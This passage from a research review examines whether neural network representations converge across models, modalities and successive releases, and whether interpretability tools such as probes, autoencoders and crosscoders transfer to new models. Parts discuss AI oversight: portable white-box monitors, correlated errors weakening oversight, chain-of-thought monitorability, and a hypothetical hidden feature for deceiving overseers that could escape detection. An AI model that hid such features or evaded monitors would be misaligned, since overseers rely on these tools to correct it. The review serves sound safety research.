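Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge only on local neighbourhood relationships, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, since two models with the same overall geometry also have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true. They found that models matched in which items are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. A version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close items was near 1 before calibration and about 0 afterwards.

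### From a thousand samples to millions

How local a set of ten neighbours is depends on the size of the sample. In a sample of 1,024 items, they are the nearest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too coarse to test whether two models have the same representation. If a small collection has one picture of a sports car, its nearest neighbour might be a bus, and a vision model and a language model can agree on the bus because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose while the language model chooses a caption that names the same make of car, so the two models no longer match even though both choices are sensible.

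Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their nearest neighbours in a larger collection. Between DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and the single-neighbour score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The scores with 15 million items are still thousands of times higher than chance, because a random match is so unlikely in a collection that large. Koepke and colleagues argue that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance doesn't amount to convergence.

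Koepke and colleagues compared models that take the same kind of input to check whether scores fall simply because the test becomes too hard in a large collection. With up to a million items, the nearest-neighbour score of two vision models or two language models fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language fell about fiftyfold. The drop between vision and language remained when they used larger models, chose the best layers again at each size, or replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words.

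However, agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1% of items. With a million items, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 than weaker ones on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%.

The comparison with same-input models isn't entirely fair, because two vision models receive the same picture, while a caption leaves most of it out. For example, a language model can't use a car's pose if the caption doesn't mention it. Koepke and colleagues address this with long captions for the images in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words, and agreement remained well below that between two vision models. This suggests that vision and language models also organise the same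 information differently. Even 500 words leave out much of a picture, though, so the result doesn't fully settle the question, and Koepke and colleagues propose testing whether an image can be reconstructed from text at all.

Their ImageNet results also complicate the idea that models agree on broad categories and differ mainly in the details. They compared how two models rank pairs of images by distance. Across all images, vision and language models agreed 51–58% as well as two vision models did. Within single categories, such as pictures of one breed of dog, they agreed 77–85% as well. For the average positions of whole categories, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Measured against the agreement between two vision models, the gap within categories was therefore not clearly larger than the gap between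 categories. The evidence that agreement is limited to broad categories comes mainly from the neighbour scores in large collections.

Koepke and colleagues also evaluated 55 language models, including many stronger than any in the original study, to test whether the original trend continues in newer models. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or simple common sense, but not when they used tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. On these tests, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than a simple average would have. Each comparison used the same vision model throughout, so that model's limits may have held down the agreement scores, although the result was the same for all four sizes of DINOv2.

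### Relations and distances

You et al. dispute the idea that convergence is only local. They point out that the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If only one of them shows a trend, either difference could be the reason.

They therefore needed a global measure that ignores distances, and used the minimum spanning tree. It is built by joining the two closest items, then repeatedly adding the shortest link between two separate groups until everything is connected. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. In the earlier example of five requests, the original tree is a chain from the shortest request to the longest, A–B–C–D–E. In the copy with stretched harmfulness, the first links join B to D, the two harmless requests, and A to E, the two harmful ones. The copy's tree has only one of the original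 four links.

You and colleagues applied this to the same 1,024 captioned images and a similar set of 204 model pairs, with the same calibration. Agreement on the tree generally rose with model size, much as the neighbour score did. Across the pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

That correlation may be less impressive than it looks, because the supposedly global measure contains a lot of local information. If no two distances are exactly equal, the tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. In a tree of 1,024 items, these links make up at least 512 of the 1,023. The remaining links, which join larger groups, are better evidence of global agreement, but the overall score doesn't separate the two kinds.

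You and colleagues then added distances. They kept the same neighbours and tree links, but counted each shared one less if the two models disagreed about its length. For a shared pair with distances $D_X$ and $D_Y$ in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model, the weight is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_X-\log D_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. If the two distances differ by 10%, the pair gets a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$, and almost 0 at $\tau = 0.01$.

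| Tolerance | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues note that these scores had to fall, because stricter weights can only lower them. The percentages would fit distances that typically differ by 10% to 20%, so the models agree only loosely on distances. More importantly for convergence, the rise with model size became flatter as the tolerance shrank, at both the local and the global scale. Larger models agreed more on which items are related, but there was much less evidence that they agreed more on how far apart those items are. You and colleagues found the same pattern with a different definition of distance and with videos instead of pictures.

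### Do these results conflict?

The findings of Gröger and colleagues and of You and colleagues conflict less than the names of the hypotheses suggest. Both groups agree that distances converge much less than neighbours do. They disagree about global structure, and that disagreement depends largely on whether a spanning tree measures it well. Both used 1,024 items, so the objection about sample size still applies to both results. A tree built from a million captions would contain much closer pairs, and the agreement between vision and language might fall there too.

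Koepke and colleagues read the calibration results differently. They think the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that did not both reflect the same coarse overlap. This explains why comparing ten nearest neighbours among a thousand items is a weak test, but not why the neighbour score kept rising with capability while calibrated CKA did not. The distinction between relations and distances explains that better. The two accounts are compatible, since models could increasingly agree on which items roughly belong together without agreeing on distances or on the closest matches.

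Only a fairly modest claim survives all three critiques. Among language models up to about 2023, the more capable ones agree more with vision models about which items are neighbours, when an item's neighbours are defined as the nearest 1% of items. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that language and vision models are approaching the same representation in every detail. Even the modest trend may have levelled off in newer models, depending on how one measures capability.

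### Agreement between language models

Almost all of this evidence concerns agreement between language and vision models. Comparing across modalities is a demanding test of the Platonic hypothesis because the models learn from different kinds of data. But the alignment argument doesn't require language models to agree with vision models. It requires one language model to represent requests much as another does, so that a developer can, for example, reuse a harmfulness direction in the next chat model.

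The direct evidence about language models is more encouraging, though there is less of it. Koepke and colleagues included pairs of language models as a baseline for their main comparison. The OpenLLaMA models with 3 and 13 billion parameters had the same nearest neighbour for about 60% of captions, and this barely changed as the collection grew from about a thousand items to a million. The distances between captions within an ImageNet category also had nearly the same ranking in six language models from several families, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. For one pair of models from different families, the correlation was lower, at 0.75, on the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and often vague.

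These results show that language models agree closely on captions, but they don't show that agreement increases with capability. Correlations are already above 0.9, so there may be little room for an increase, and a high level of agreement matters more for reusing tools than a rising one. However, the two OpenLLaMA models belong to the same family, and the wider comparison used descriptions of everyday objects. Two models can agree on which captions describe dogs and still differ on whether a locksmith's question resembles a burglar's. Even if the test included such questions, that difference might barely affect the scores, just as removing the harmfulness neuron barely changed CKA in the five-request example.

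The best evidence for a trend within one modality is still the comparison of 78 vision models by Huh and colleagues. The width effect can't explain this trend, because they used the neighbour score. The trend would support the alignment argument more strongly if it also held among language models. To test this, researchers could give language models of increasing capability the same large set of requests, including pairs that differ only in the harm they would do, and check whether the calibrated neighbour scores rise.

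## Does agreement among today's models extend to their successors?

The second step of the optimistic argument requires a model to resemble its successor. Most of the evidence so far compares models of the same generation, which could resemble each other without resembling their successors.

### Contemporaries and successors

Suppose two developers, A and B, each release a chat model one year and a new one the next. Both older models arrange requests mainly by wording, so they represent "How do I kill a frozen program?" much like "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" Both newer models arrange requests by what an answer would let the user do, so they represent the frozen program question much like one about restarting a computer. The CKA scores in this invented example are as follows.

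| | Older A | Older B | Newer A | Newer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Older B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Newer A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Newer B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |

A researcher who compared only models from the same year would find a score of 0.9 in both years, and might conclude that language models share one way of representing requests. The score could rise to 0.95 in a third year even if the newest models were no closer to the first ones.

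A low score between generations doesn't always mean that the generations differ, because individual models may simply be erratic. CKA is a cosine between two models' tables of input similarities, which makes it possible to separate these explanations. Treat each table as a pattern common to the model's generation plus a deviation peculiar to that model. If the deviations are unrelated to one another and to the common patterns, then

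$$s_{\text{across}}=\rho\,\sqrt{s_{\text{old}}\;s_{\text{new}}}$$

where $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the scores within each generation, $s_{\text{across}}$ is the score between them, and $\rho$ is the similarity of the two common patterns. In the example $\rho$ is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so the pattern itself has changed. But suppose the older models agreed with each other at only 0.2 and the newer ones at 0.8. A single unchanged pattern, with $\rho=1$, would then also give 0.4 across the generations. That would be good news for continuity, since the newer models would have a cleaner version of what the older ones already had. Researchers therefore need all three scores, calibrated for chance, to tell whether a generation has changed.

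Huh and colleagues write that the next generation of larger models might be even more aligned "with each other", which is a prediction about models of the same generation. Their broader idea that models converge on a common endpoint does suggest similarity across generations, but only once both generations are close to that endpoint. They accept that a network with a million parameters may detect a dog quite differently from one with a billion.

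### Three pressures towards convergence

Whether the agreement will last depends on what causes it. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures, all of which should grow with scale.

The first comes from the number of tasks. Each task rules out the representations that can't support it, so fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. A model that only has to tell French requests from English ones can arrange them in many ways, but far fewer arrangements also separate topics, tones and degrees of harm. Predicting text counts as many tasks at once, because continuing a legal brief requires different knowledge from continuing a recipe.

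The second is capacity. If a training objective has a best representation, small models may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations instead. Larger models can get closer to it, and therefore closer to one another.

A large model can also fit the same data in many more ways than a small one, which ought to make large models less alike. Huh and colleagues propose that a third pressure, a bias towards simple solutions, offsets this. Neural networks have this bias even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity, and Huh and colleagues hypothesize that it is stronger in larger networks.

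None of these pressures guarantees that a successor resembles its predecessor. Adding tasks narrows the successor's options and may rule out the predecessor's representation, since one that supports ten tasks may fail at ninety others. If the older model was too small to come near the best representation, the capacity argument implies that the successor's should differ. The best representation also depends on the objective, so it may change when developers move from training models to predict text to rewarding them for completing tasks.

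Huh and colleagues also mention less fundamental causes of convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and they favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Models could converge for these reasons even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

The timing of convergence provides some evidence about its cause. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) followed independently trained image networks through their first ten epochs (passes through the ImageNet training images). They rotated one network's activations to best fit another's and measured the correlation. Nearly all the eventual agreement formed within the first epoch, well before the networks could classify images accurately. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the networks agree mainly because they see similar images and have similar architectures,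 which they present as evidence against the task explanation.

The result weakens the task explanation but doesn't rule it out. The classification task starts changing the weights with the first batch of images, so it could shape a representation before accuracy is high. These networks were also trained on only one task, whereas Huh and colleagues' argument is about what happens as the number of tasks grows.

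Kapoor and colleagues also tested the networks on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, which had the same broad categories as ImageNet but looked different. The early layers agreed almost as well as before, but the deeper layers diverged, especially on images that differed more from the training set. This is a concern for alignment because abstract features tend to be in deeper layers, and because the inputs developers worry about most, such as a new kind of attack, are often unlike the training data. However, agreement in the deeper layers was higher where the networks classified the unfamiliar images more accurately, which fits the view that competent models are alike.

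### Shared data, architecture and teachers

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of shared data by training pairs of small models whose training sets had anywhere from none to all of their examples in common. They kept the architecture, task and amount of data fixed, and repeated each comparison with ten pairs of image models or six pairs of text models. CKA rose steadily with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, both on data like the training set and on unfamiliar data. The trend was less consistent for models that learned to compress and rebuild images. The width bias in CKA is unlikely to explain the rise, since both models in a pair had the same width.

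They then held the data constant and varied the task. Every picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each learned two attributes, one of them shared, and at the highest both learned shape, digit and colour together. CKA rose again with overlap, so shared data isn't the only cause of similarity. But the number of classes also rose, from about ten to 800, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a task from that of having a harder one. Either effect would fit Huh and colleagues' first pressure.

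Commercial language models share much of their training data. Li, Vu and colleagues note that the GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable at this scale, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open problem.

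The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that generate text one token at a time and found CKA scores of 0.16 to 0.42 between their middle layers. Their scores with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads the whole text at once, were at most 0.11. This suggests that models with the same kind of architecture are more alike, but FLAN-T5's different training objective could also explain the gap. The raw scores are also hard to interpret, because Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 scored about 0.81 with random weights but only about 0.01 once trained.

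Models may also resemble each other because one learned from another's outputs. If a developer trains a model on a rival's answers, the two models may become more alike without moving closer to a common endpoint. A developer can also use its current model to produce training data for the next one, which would help continuity. Little is known about how much internal similarity training on another model's outputs creates. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) cites experiments on subliminal transfer, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs show no sign of it. The effect was weak or absent between model families, although it persisted despite some differences in the models' initial training. This suggests that imitating outputs copies hidden traits mainly when the two models already have much in common.

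The data, architecture and teacher models that today's models share will carry over to the next generation only if developers keep them. Insofar as continuity depends on these shared factors, forecasting it requires predicting what developers will choose to do.

### Shared mistakes

Researchers who can't look inside models can still compare their mistakes. If two models often choose the same wrong answer, they may be reasoning in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

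Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more mistakes. Even after accounting for these links, more accurate models shared more mistakes than less accurate ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared mistakes in a more specialised test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

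Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so agreement alone proves little. Their score is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate groups had clearly higher scores. But because the comparisons stayed within groups, they show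 that strong models resemble other strong models, not that they resemble the weaker models before them.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. Some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong options are tempting to everyone, so independent models may make the same mistakes. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data from Kim and colleagues with a model from educational testing,

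$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the ability of model $j$, $d_i$ reflects how easy item $i$ is, $a_i$ is how strongly the item depends on ability, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard one. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

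However, this correction can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement almost disappeared, then returned as they added models from other developers. If all the models in a sample have the same blind spot, the analysis counts the affected questions as difficult and the shared mistakes as expected. Jo and colleagues say the data cannot show which interpretation is right. Nikhil Garg co-authored both this paper and the earlier one, so the challenge comes partly from the original team. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and doubt that difficulty explains their trend.

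The excess agreement, if real, is evidence about behaviour. Goel and colleagues cite the argument that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, so shared mistakes can indicate shared mechanisms. But different mechanisms can also produce the same mistake. Suppose the wrong option in a legal question states a rule that parliament has repealed. One model might choose it because it memorised an old textbook, and another because it misread the date in the question. An interpretability tool that detects the memorised textbook would miss the misread date.

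In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran a file-compression program on 38 models' answers to open-ended questions. If two models' answers compress better together than separately, they share patterns, even if those patterns have little to do with meaning. On separate tests, the excess of shared mistakes averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most shared patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the fewest. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. Outputs can therefore help predict which models will fail together, but Tieman and Markou stress that a finite set of outputs doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

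### Successive releases

Successive releases show that contemporary models can change together. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether a confident tag such as "right?" makes models more likely to agree. In five of six model families, the tag left the oldest releases unaffected or more likely to agree, and made the newest ones less likely to. Among OpenAI's models, it raised agreement by 4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in the two newest models. Developers might have changed their training to discourage flattery, or more capable models might resist it on their own, and the data can't separate these causes. Part of the older models' agreement also came from a tendency to answer "yes". Still, models from different companies moved in the same direction, away from their own predecessors, as in the invented example.

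Such changes may be concentrated at major releases. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) scored models on several undesirable tendencies. Across four major version changes, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Across three smaller updates, it scored lower in 12 of 22, which is close to chance. Major releases often involve much more retraining than small updates, which may leave most of a model intact.

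Other comparisons of outputs find more continuity. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026), 21 of 32 models gave answers most similar to those of another model in their own family, and successive releases have differed less since 2024 than before. But the choice of measure can affect the conclusion. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared fifteen open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Over that time, different models' answers became 10% closer in meaning but moved apart on several other measures.

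Direct comparisons of successive models' internals are rarer. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared the weights of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from the same company that differ in architecture and training data. On its similarity score, unrelated models averaged 0.311, models from the same series averaged 0.650, and pairs across the two Qwen generations averaged 0.479, about halfway between. Individual cross-generation pairs ranged from 0.310, about the average for unrelated models, to 0.588. This is limited evidence for continuity, because networks with different weights can have similar representations, and similar weights don't guarantee similar computations.

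*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how models arrange emotions relative to one another, and found much closer representations. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion had a correlation of 0.919, the highest of any pair of chat models in the study. But the later model is the smaller one, so this isn't a test of a more capable successor. The later model may also have been trained on the earlier one's outputs, in which case distillation would explain part of the similarity.

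Researchers can use crosscoders to look for features that one model has and another lacks. To offset crosscoders' bias towards shared features, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. It compared Qwen with Llama and found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and a Llama feature that controls claims of American exceptionalism. The two models are contemporaries, but the result shows that a model can have politically important features that another lacks, even if the two agree on most inputs.

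The bias towards shared features is a greater problem when a new release has a different design. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a conventional model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. The standard crosscoder overestimated how much the two had in common. Even after the researchers changed the method, some features it classified as shared pointed in nearly opposite directions in the two models. So when a crosscoder finds few differences between a model and its successor, it may have missed some.

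### Carrying tools to a new version

Developers could also test continuity by trying tools built for an earlier model on a new one. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that a probe trained at one stage of a model's training can lose accuracy after further updates, even though the later model is a direct continuation of the earlier one.

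Tools carry over best between models that inherited the same weights. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) transferred steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between models derived from the same base model, within both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and the vectors helped in most cases. But a successor trained from scratch does not inherit its predecessor's weights.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) notes that when old tools don't work directly on a new model, researchers have to translate between the two models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) does this with a linear map. Fitting the map requires activations from both models, so developers can't use it to inspect a successor before training it.

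Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs, or anchors, instead of by its raw activations. This allowed the same probe to be used on different models. They measured how often a probe ranks an example with the property it detects above one without it, where chance is 50%. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the advantage over chance that they had on their own model. At that rate, a probe that ranked 90% of pairs correctly on its own model would rank at least 84% correctly on the new one. These probes also lost less accuracy than standard ones after model updates.

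Transfer varied by task and model, which these averages don't show. It sometimes failed even when a new probe could easily read the property in the target model. The target still had the information but encoded it differently, so a developer relying on the old probe could wrongly conclude that the property was missing.

The fifteen open models in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* would suit a more direct test, because every family has one release per year. Researchers could give them all the same requests, calculate calibrated similarity scores within and between years, and check whether the common pattern had changed. Outsiders can't do this with closed models, because their developers don't publish the weights or, as *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* points out, the parameter counts. Tieman and Markou compared outputs partly because the internal mechanisms of proprietary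 models are generally unavailable.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can give some indirect information, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported lower chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. For now, outsiders who want to know what changes inside successive frontier models have to extrapolate from open ones. The Qwen and Llama comparisons above used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

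## Do models of different sizes share features and circuits?

The third step of the optimistic argument is that models with similar representations also compute in similar ways. A similarity score for a whole layer can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether the layer's individual parts match. Researchers have therefore looked for parts that recur across models, first single neurons, then features and circuits.

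### Few neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Matches should be easiest to find between models this similar. The researchers ran all five on 100 million tokens of text, correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the others, and kept its best match in each of the others.

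With so many candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by luck. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues also mixed the neurons of each layer at random, which keeps the layer's information but destroys its individual neurons, and found the best correlation among the mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its best correlations exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed the threshold of 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from an open research family. The drop from GPT-2 small to medium is weak evidence that larger models share fewer neurons, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size but also has a low share. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open and note that the threshold is arbitrary.

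The neurons that do recur are usually easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a universal neuron that responds to that letter. Others respond to medical text or to any token that follows a comma.

The roles that neurons play recur across models more widely than individual neurons do. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a group take over. This order was the same in all five versions of the model, and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A researcher studying a larger model would probably find this sequence of roles, but not one particular year neuron.

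### Matching features instead of neurons

Models may still share features that each spreads over different neurons, and researchers can look for these features with sparse autoencoders. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to compare several pairs of models, including the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2.

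Features were paired by how strongly their activations correlated. Pairs were then dropped if they responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, if the two features' five most activating tokens had no word in common, or if they included a feature already used in another pair. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

Lan and colleagues next asked whether the surviving features are arranged similarly in both models. Each feature has a direction that the autoencoder adds to the activations when the feature is active. They compared these directions with two scores. The first, SVCCA, keeps the main axes of variation in each model and measures how well linear combinations of them correlate. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures the distance between every two features in each model and correlates the two sets of distances. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairing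 of features between the models.

For a middle layer of each Gemma-2 model, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was only 0.195, though shuffled pairs scored nearly zero. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the same two models and got similar results: SVCCA peaked at 0.73 and RSA at 0.22. Agreement was much weaker in the early layers, where SVCCA was about 0.35.

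The two scores differ so much because stretching changes distances but has little effect on SVCCA. A linear map can therefore translate many of the shared features from one model to the other, even though the distances between those features differ across the two models. You et al. found a similar contrast between relations and distances when they compared models on captions.

These scores cover only the features that survived the filters. If the 9-billion-parameter model has a feature for deceiving its overseers and the 2-billion-parameter model has none, that feature will have no close match, and the filters will probably remove it before scoring. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a notable fraction of features appear in only one autoencoder, though a failed match does not necessarily mean that the models differ.

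Lan and colleagues also compared two generations of the same size, the 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-1 and Gemma-2. They grouped features by topic and found an SVCCA of 0.66 for people and their roles, 0.60 for emotions and 0.46 for time. For countries it was 0.39, which was not significantly above the shuffled baseline of 0.17. This supports the second step of the argument as well as the third, although both generations come from one developer and share a tokenizer. A comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 gave weaker evidence. Only 7% of the pairs were kept, and SVCCA was 0.3. However, the comparison used a late layer, one of the models had chat training, and the autoencoders differed in size and design.

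Son and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that developers could build interpretability tools on the 2-billion-parameter model and deploy them "unchanged" on the 9-billion-parameter one. SVCCA is high when some linear map connects the two sets of features, so a developer would still have to find that map and apply it to the tool.

### Moving an autoencoder to a larger model

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) compared models from the same family. They trained two affine maps (linear plus a constant offset) together, one from the small model's residual stream to the large model's and one back. Training minimized the error in each direction and penalized the maps if going up and back down failed to return the original activations.

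With these maps, an autoencoder trained on the small model can work on the large one. The large model's activations go down through one map, the autoencoder finds the features, and the result goes back up through the other map. Because the maps are affine, the three operations combine into a single autoencoder for the large model. Ignoring the offsets, its weights are

$$W_{\text{enc}}'=P_{\text{down}}W_{\text{enc}}\qquad\qquad W_{\text{dec}}'=W_{\text{dec}}P_{\text{up}}$$

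where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the original encoder and decoder, and $P_{\text{down}}$ and $P_{\text{up}}$ are the matrices of the two maps. If one column of the encoder detected harmfulness in the small model, the corresponding new column should detect it in the large one.

The transferred autoencoder worked, but clearly worse than one trained on the large model itself. For the Gemma-2 pair, it left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% without the transfer. This is partly because the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in the small model and 3,584 in the large one, so the transferred autoencoder can only detect what lies in a 2,304-dimensional subspace of the larger stream. It could miss a mechanism that is new in the larger model and lies outside that subspace.

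The transferred autoencoder was more useful as a starting point. On the Pythia models, further training brought it to a high level of accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation spent on the maps. The large model evidently shares many of the small one's features, since starting from them saved so much computation.

Chen and colleagues also used the maps for stitching, running the first layers of one model and the last layers of the other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

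| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

No combination did better than the small model alone. Feeding the small Gemma into the large one raised the large model's loss by 0.92, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell by a factor of about $e^{0.92}$, or 2.5. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as supporting a weak form of universality. The GPT-2 result supports this interpretation well, but the Gemma result shows a considerable gap between the models. The losses may exaggerate the differences, because Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to reproduce activations, not to predict text. Csiszárik and colleagues found in image networks that maps fitted this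 way can fail even when a better map exists.

Some kinds of feature transferred more reliably than others. To classify features, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences on different topics while keeping their structure, for example turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and semantic if it responded only to some, such as one for food. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific topics. Steering vectors that changed the language of Gemma's answers similarly gave good results for some languages and poor ones for others.

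A few features also kept their function. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head, a component that brings in information from other positions in the text. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it switched off a head there too. But it also increased the activity of another head, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why. A feature can therefore keep its role in a larger model and have a second role that nobody would have predicted from the small one.

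### Induction heads

The strongest evidence that circuits are universal comes from the circuit that completes repeated text. If a story begins "Dr Ibarra opened the door" and later repeats "Dr", "Ibarra" is a good guess for the next word, even if the model never saw that name in training. Transformers usually make this guess with two attention heads in different layers.

1. When the model processes the first "Ibarra", a head in an early layer looks one position back. It adds to the residual stream at "Ibarra" the information that the preceding word was "Dr".
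2. When the model reaches the second "Dr", a head in a later layer searches for positions whose preceding word was "Dr". This is the induction head. It finds "Ibarra" because of what the earlier head wrote there.
3. The induction head copies "Ibarra" from that position and raises its probability as the next word.

The induction head has to be in a later layer because it can only find a label that an earlier layer has already written. To look for induction heads in a new model, researchers give it a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so a head that consistently attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy is very likely an induction head. The test doesn't require the head to be in the same layer or position as in any other model.

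Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form in transformers of many sizes, from two-layer toy models to models with billions of parameters. Their evidence that these heads cause models to learn from context was strong in small attention-only models but mainly correlational in large ones. Induction heads are also an unusually favourable example of a shared circuit. Almost all text repeats itself, so the circuit is useful to every language model early in training, and attention is well suited to building it. Neither reason applies to a circuit for deciding whether to mislead a user.

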